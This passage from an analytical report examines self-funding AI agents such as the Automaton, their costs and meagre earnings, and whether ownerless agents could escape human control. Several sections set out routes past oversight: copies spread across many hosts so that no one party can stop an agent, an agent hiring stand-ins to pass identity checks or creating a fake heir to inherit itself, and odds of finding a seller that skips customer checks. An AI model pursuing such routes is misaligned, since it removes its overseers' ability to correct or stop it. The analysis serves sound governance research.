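The true average must be lower, because the revenue also includes rent for ordinary processors, memory and storage. The figure also combines different kinds of GPU. It therefore can't show whether Akash is cheaper than a conventional cloud for the same chip.

Allen and colleagues conclude that decentralized AI still needs "more rigorous and direct cost comparisons" with centralized services. In their view, the industry has focused on showing it can train large models on scattered machines and has not yet measured where it could compete on price. For an agent, a fair comparison would also need to count failed jobs, the cost of exchanging its money for ACT, and whatever token holders pay on its behalf.

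### Buying without a name

A program can take part in Akash's auction by signing blockchain transactions, which requires a wallet but no bank account. The more convenient services also require accounts. Akash Agents, launched in March 2026, installs an agent with one click but requires the user to supply access keys from AkashML and Akash's web console. The issuer can normally cancel such a key, so an agent that relies on one depends on a company for access.

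Whether an agent can be cut off depends more on which model it uses than on which server it rents. AkashML offers open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download, including Llama, Qwen and GLM. If AkashML turned an agent away, the agent could rent a machine from someone else and run the same model. The developer of a closed model keeps the numbers and decides who may use them, so an agent that loses access can't restore it by renting another server.

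A small agent may not be able to afford that independence. A GPU at $1.40 an hour costs about $1,000 a month if it runs all the time, and the largest open models need several. An agent that uses a model only occasionally would save money by buying answers one at a time from a company that spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers. Open-weight models still help such an agent, because several companies can offer the same model and the agent can switch between companies.

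The people who run Akash can also change the market. Overclock Labs, which created Akash, coordinates the software. A foundation pays for community programs, and AKT holders vote on upgrades. After a proposal passed with 97% in favor, Akash (2026) announced on 2 November 2026 that it would move to the Solana blockchain over 24 months. AKT holders will be able to exchange their tokens for new ones through a website. An agent whose code covered only the old blockchain would miss the exchange and might keep opening auctions that nobody answered.

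### The Automaton

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released the Automaton, an AI agent that is supposed to earn enough to pay for its computing or stop running. Conway Research's *Automaton* documentation calls it the first AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve". When first started, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to a hosting service. The person who launches it, called the creator, gives it a name and initial instructions. The agent then repeatedly checks its balance and history, chooses an action and looks at the result.

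As its credit runs low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks. Close to zero, it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for "any path to revenue". At zero, it stops. This makes the remaining money last longer, but the agent is using its weakest model when it most needs a good idea for earning more.

An Automaton can keep running on credit given by its creator just as well as on income from sales, because the code includes a command for the creator to add credit. Conway Research nevertheless describes honest work as the agent's only way to survive.

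The hosting service, Conway Cloud, was Wen's own project, and he bought servers for it himself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he described loading $1,000 of server credit at a time and watching agents use it up within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards, so at least some of the agents were running on his money. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes the arrangement as an open-source "body" with a closed-source "vital system".

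The models on offer were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control access to the first three, so each could cut off the agents that used its model. Only Kimi K2.5 has open weights, which another host could run.

An Automaton can rewrite most of its own code, but not its "constitution", three laws that forbid it to harm or deceive people and require it to earn its keep. Conway Research calls these laws immutable, but they are less fixed than Tornado Cash's pools, because the code is public under a license that allows changes and anyone could launch a version with different laws. The creator is also allowed to inspect every change the agent makes. Conway Research doesn't describe any sealed hardware, so whoever administers the machine can presumably copy the wallet's key.

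### What the agents earned

Wen told his interviewers that thousands of Automatons were checking his code repository for updates. This is evidence that many copies were running, but not that any made money. He was vague about which strategies worked, saying that a profitable agent would keep its method secret, as human traders do. But he could have published the agents' combined income without revealing how they earned it.

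The most detailed account of a single run is second-hand. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd examined an unnamed project with the same sales pitch as the Automaton. A user had reported running the agent for 14 days, during which it completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model output and earned nothing. The goals included compiling lists of prospects and "Create live proposal batch #265". vmxd thought the software was well made, but pointed out that a wallet lets an agent spend money without helping it find customers.

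Tiphis's post *Surviving as an AI Agent* is presented as written by an agent called Fortune Cat after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The agent had $7.61 left and had launched 371 smaller agents, all of which had stopped. The post lists "revenue models that actually work", starting with tips for articles, and ends with a request for tips, but it doesn't report income from any of the models.

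A third agent, whose blog samiopenlife hosts, reported spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days. Its bids for work on one platform all failed, and another platform listed it but never sent it a job. All five of its sales channels broke down within about 40 days.

Nobody has audited these three reports, and they are not a fair sample, because failed agents make good stories and the owners of successful ones have a reason to keep quiet. But publicity would also help a successful agent find customers, so the lack of even one well-documented profit counts against Wen's claim.

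### Buterin's two objections

Vitalik Buterin criticized the project on 19 February 2026. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his main complaint, that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. He wrote that for now it produces "slop" instead of solving useful problems for people. The agent that wrote hundreds of proposals for nobody fits that description. An employee who did the same would hear from a manager within a day or two, but the agent's only feedback was its falling balance.

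According to CryptoRank, he also objected that a supposedly decentralized project sent its work through the servers of large technology companies. This is true of most of the Automaton's models, though Wen had bought some of the machines himself.

Running open-weight models on machines from many owners would solve the second problem, but it would make the first one worse. An Automaton that no company could cut off would have even less contact with people who could tell it that its work was useless, or stop it if the work became harmful. Wen answers that people will build such agents anyway, and that it is safer to do so in public, where others can watch. Publishing the code lets outsiders study the design, but it gives them no way to correct an agent that is already running.

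### A monthly budget

Published figures give a rough monthly budget for a small agent. Conway Research complains that an AI "cannot buy a $5 server", and $5 is a plausible monthly rent for a very basic one. The agent that vmxd describes spent $39.26 on its model in 14 days, or $84.13 per 30 days at that rate. An agent that makes 100 payments a day and has to cover the network fee of about 0.12 cents on each would pay about $3.60 in fees over 30 days.

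| Monthly cost | With the model as used | With a model 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Model output | $84.13 | $8.41 |
| Payment fees | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Total | $92.73 | $17.01 |

The second column uses Tiphis's estimate that switching to a smaller model saves about 90%. Neither column includes taxes, failed purchases or the cost of paying a programmer to fix the agent when it breaks.

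How much the agent must sell depends on its price. At 0.6 cents, the typical x402 payment on Base, it needs more than 15,000 sales a month to cover $92.73, which is about 37 times what the median selling address there took in during August 2026. Larger jobs make the sum look easier. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley illustrate the idea with an agent that earns $5 from online work, such as designing a poster, and pays $0.75 in running costs. If each job adds $0.75 to this agent's expenses, the number of jobs it needs is

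$$\frac{92.73}{5 - 0.75} \approx 22 \text{ a month}.$$

With the cheaper model, the agent needs about four $5 sales a day to break even, as long as customers will still pay that price for the model's output. The more expensive agent on samiopenlife would have needed six $5 sales a day to cover its daily budget of $30, even if the jobs had added nothing to its costs. Over 79 days, it earned the equivalent of ten such sales.

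Most of the saving comes from the model, so a cheaper server would hardly help. An agent that starts with $100 and earns nothing lasts about 32 days on the first budget and 176 on the second. When the money runs out, its creator has to decide whether to send more.

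## Whether such an entity could outlast the people behind it

An agent's creator may not be around to decide whether to send it more money. The creator may have died, lost the key that gives access to the agent, or forgotten about it. An agent with money left would keep paying for its server, and nothing on the blockchain would show that its creator was gone.

### Two arguments about control

One argument holds that people always remain in control.

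1. An entity that does business needs servers, an AI model, software updates and buyers.
2. People supply all of these.
3. Suppliers can stop supplying.
4. People can therefore always stop the entity.

The opposing argument holds that control can lapse without anyone taking it.

1. A person controls an entity only while they can give it instructions and pay attention to what it does.
2. Owners die, lose keys and lose interest.
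3. The program keeps paying its suppliers, and they keep serving it.
4. An entity can therefore end up with nobody in control.

Both conclusions can be true of the same agent. For years after a man dies, a hosting company might be able to switch off his agent but have no reason to do so.

### Who would actually stop it

To stop an agent deliberately, a person needs the technical means, some knowledge of what it is doing, a reason to act and legal authority, and often no single person has all four.

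| Person | Means | Knowledge | Reason | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's heir | None without the key | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| The owner of the machine | Can turn it off | Little, if the program is in a TEE | Little, while the rent arrives | Usually |
| The stablecoin issuer | Can freeze its own token | Only if someone reports the agent | Little, for small sums | Usually |
| Someone the agent has cheated | None | Yes | Yes | Only through a court |

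Hu and Fangting imagine a father's agent that goes on trading after he dies. His family has a death certificate, a will and a court order but no address to serve them at, so they would have to find out who runs the machine and persuade that person to act. The argument for permanent human control therefore also depends on the premise that people who know about a problem can reach people who can stop it. That was true after the Binance theft, but it is much less likely to be true for an agent that cheats thousands of people out of a few cents each.

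An agent is also harder to stop if it has several suppliers of the same service. If ten hosts each run a copy and one refuses to continue, that host loses its rent while the other nine copies keep running. To stop the agent, all ten would have to act together, possibly under the laws of ten countries. An agent that depends on one company's closed model is much easier to stop, because that company can cut off access on its own.

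People may not need to stop the agent, though. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For instance, a bank can protect its customers from an agent nobody can switch off by rejecting any payment order they haven't approved.

### What wears out

The argument that control can lapse assumes that the program keeps working, but it might stop working before its money runs out. The original Spore.fun agent had $114,072 in its wallet in May 2025. If it cost $92.73 a month to run, like the small agent budgeted earlier, that sum would last about 102 years without any sales, assuming prices stayed the same.

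An agent's savings might lose most of their value if it kept them in a volatile token. Its software would age too. Changes like Akash's planned move to another blockchain could make it incompatible, and a company can retire a closed model at any time. An agent can keep using an open-weight model for as long as it can find a machine to run it, but customers may prefer newer models.

Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of a change that stops the agent unless someone repairs it. Without repairs, its chance of lasting ten years is

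$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

If the agent can fix nine out of ten such problems itself, the yearly risk falls to 2%, and its chance of lasting ten years rises to about 82%. Much depends on how well agents can maintain their own software. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib noted in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI systems could complete programming tasks that take experts nearly five hours. The research group METR has since put one model's limit at 16 hours or more, though its measure only requires a model to complete tasks of that length half the time. Programming skill also doesn't help an agent that has already lost its server or its model, because the agent can no longer work on the problem.

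A smart contract avoids most of this decay because it needs neither a server nor a model. Allen and colleagues list "rogue smart contracts" and unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and say researchers still need to establish which of these threats are realistic. A rogue contract might hold a reward for a crime and pay it automatically, even after its author had died. But it would need information about whether someone had committed the crime, and whoever supplied that information could refuse.

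### Agents without principals

Hu and Fangting's August 2026 account of abandoned agents is speculative design. They invent a document from the future to explore a problem, and do not report on agents that exist. They call an agent feral, like a domestic animal gone wild, when the person it acts for dies, loses the keys or belongs to a DAO whose members stop taking part.

They expect a feral agent's behavior to drift as its memory grows, new models replace old ones, and markets reward whatever keeps it solvent. Nobody notices or corrects its departure from its original purpose. They compare such an agent to free-ranging cats, which kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States just by being normal, capable hunters.

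The comparison with cats works better for a population of agents than for one agent. Cats breed, so the better hunters leave more offspring. A single agent that fails to earn money stops, and market competition can select for successful agents only if there are many agents and the successful ones are copied. Spore.fun was an attempt to create such a population, but its later generations depended on repairs by programmers.

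Anyone could revive a bankrupt feral agent by sending it money, as long as its program and key still existed. On the cheaper of the two budgets worked out earlier, $17 would pay for a month. A donor might do this for selfish reasons, such as owning tokens whose price would rise if the agent came back. Hu and Fangting suggest that whoever recaptures an ownerless agent might become its owner, as with wild animals, and they count funding it again as a form of recapture. Under such a rule, the donor would be responsible for what the agent did, but a victim might struggle to identify a donor who paid from an anonymous address.

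### Whether institutions would still need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labor and consent. People have influence through their votes and purchases, but also because states need taxpayers and soldiers and companies need workers. In the United States, pay for labor amounts to about 60% of economic output.

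If AI systems replaced most workers, people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their power as consumers. A government that taxed AI profits would depend less on its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. Companies and states would automate to keep up with their rivals, even if no AI system plotted against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of human influence could become permanent, and mention in passing that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves".

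Ownerless firms would make this problem worse in one respect. A fully automated company with shareholders still pays its profits to people, who can spend them on things people want. An ownerless firm with no staff to strike or refuse orders could spend everything on computing power.

So far, though, such entities offer little support for the argument. By Hodge's strict test, AI agents spent only about $10,000 a month through x402. Most agents with published accounts were funded by their creators or by people who bought their tokens, so they still needed people in the way that Kulveit and colleagues say keeps institutions responsive. DAOs are better evidence that people can keep formal control and stop using it, since holders voted with only about 5% of tokens. But machines had not replaced the holders who didn't vote.

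These agents' failure to earn enough to support themselves is not strong evidence against the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* either, because ordinary companies could automate their work without becoming ownerless.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the gains from trading with people fall to zero as AI systems stop depending on them. One objection is that very unequal partners can keep benefiting each other, as humans and domesticated animals do. The paper responds that humans would then be the domesticated partner. Another objection is that AI might make the economy so large that people would need only a small part of it. If people need half of today's output, they would need 5% of an economy ten times as large. The paper accepts that growth makes the problem easier but argues that something would still have to ensure that people got their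 5%.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. People who expect to lose their influence may organize, protest or fight, and their fears can change events before the technology does. Ethereum's users did something similar in 2016, when they organized within weeks to reverse the theft from The DAO.

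Kulveit and colleagues consider a similar objection, that governments, markets and culture will keep one another in check. They reply that their influence on one another can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A government that supported its unemployed citizens out of AI profits would also gain power over them. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that a gradual decline would go unopposed, but doesn't show that the opposition would win. His objection is also more convincing for losses people notice, such as mass unemployment, than for thousands of small abandoned programs.

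*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment. People must lose their influence and have no realistic way to ever regain it, so dependence or a temporary loss of control is not enough. A merely neglected agent does not meet this standard as long as someone could still find its host or freeze its money.

### A named owner for every agent

The most direct remedy is to require a human owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to link an agent to a person or company, much as a license plate links a car to its driver. An intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it only for legal action. Arbel and colleagues go further and propose an "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits.

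A named owner may have no real control. Someone could pay a stranger to register as the owner, and a victim who traced the agent would find a person who had no money and didn't know what the agent had done. A genuine owner can also die after registering.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, would give each agent authority from a human for a limited time. If the owner has to renew it every $T$ days and dies at a random point in that period, the agent keeps its authority for an average of

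$$\frac{T}{2}\ \text{days}$$

after the death. That is about six months with yearly renewal and 15 days with monthly renewal. An owner who got tired of monthly renewals might let the agent handle them, which would defeat the purpose.

Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When the owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, a community vote chooses a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent becomes common property.

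The paper then describes problems with its own rule. Thieves could take over an agent by bribing witnesses to declare its living owner dead. An heir to a valuable agent would also gain from the owner's death, so the rule might encourage murder. Waiting periods and proof that the owner is alive would help against false reports, but they would bring back the officials that blockchains were supposed to replace. An agent could also hire people to pass identity checks on its behalf, create a fake human heir and inherit itself. The fictional rule also binds only agents whose developers adopt it.

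### Registers and checks on buyers

A register would let other people find out whether an agent has an owner. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe one that they built for the Chinese state and planned to open in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the owner is but not which agents they have, while the State Information Center knows which agents share an owner but not the owner's name. A legal authority needs information from both to identify an agent's owner. Businesses that deal with the agent never learn the name, so a victim must persuade the authorities to trace the owner.

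He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the register. Registration is voluntary under current law. A person who proves their identity once can register any number of agents, so one paid stand-in could register a whole fleet. The two agencies belong to the same state, which can compel both. The register also works only inside China unless other countries agree to recognize it, and it keeps no record of what an agent does through services that don't check its credentials. Chan and colleagues likewise say that agent identities in general are useful only if others recognize them.

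Checks by companies that sell computing power would catch unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues compare a copied AI model without resources to DNA in a test tube, because it can do nothing until someone runs it. They expect sellers to prefer registered firms, whose contracts a court would enforce. But x402 sellers receive payment before they deliver, which gives them less need of a court, so a law would probably have to require the checks.

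Even then, an agent needs only one seller who ignores the law. If it approaches 50 sellers and each has an independent 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

The agent would find a server 92% of the time. Customer checks would work better against an agent that runs a very large model itself, because fewer sellers have enough processors. A smaller agent could rent a cheap server and buy answers from an AI company, so that company would have to check its customers too. A registered customer could legally rent a server and let the agent use it.
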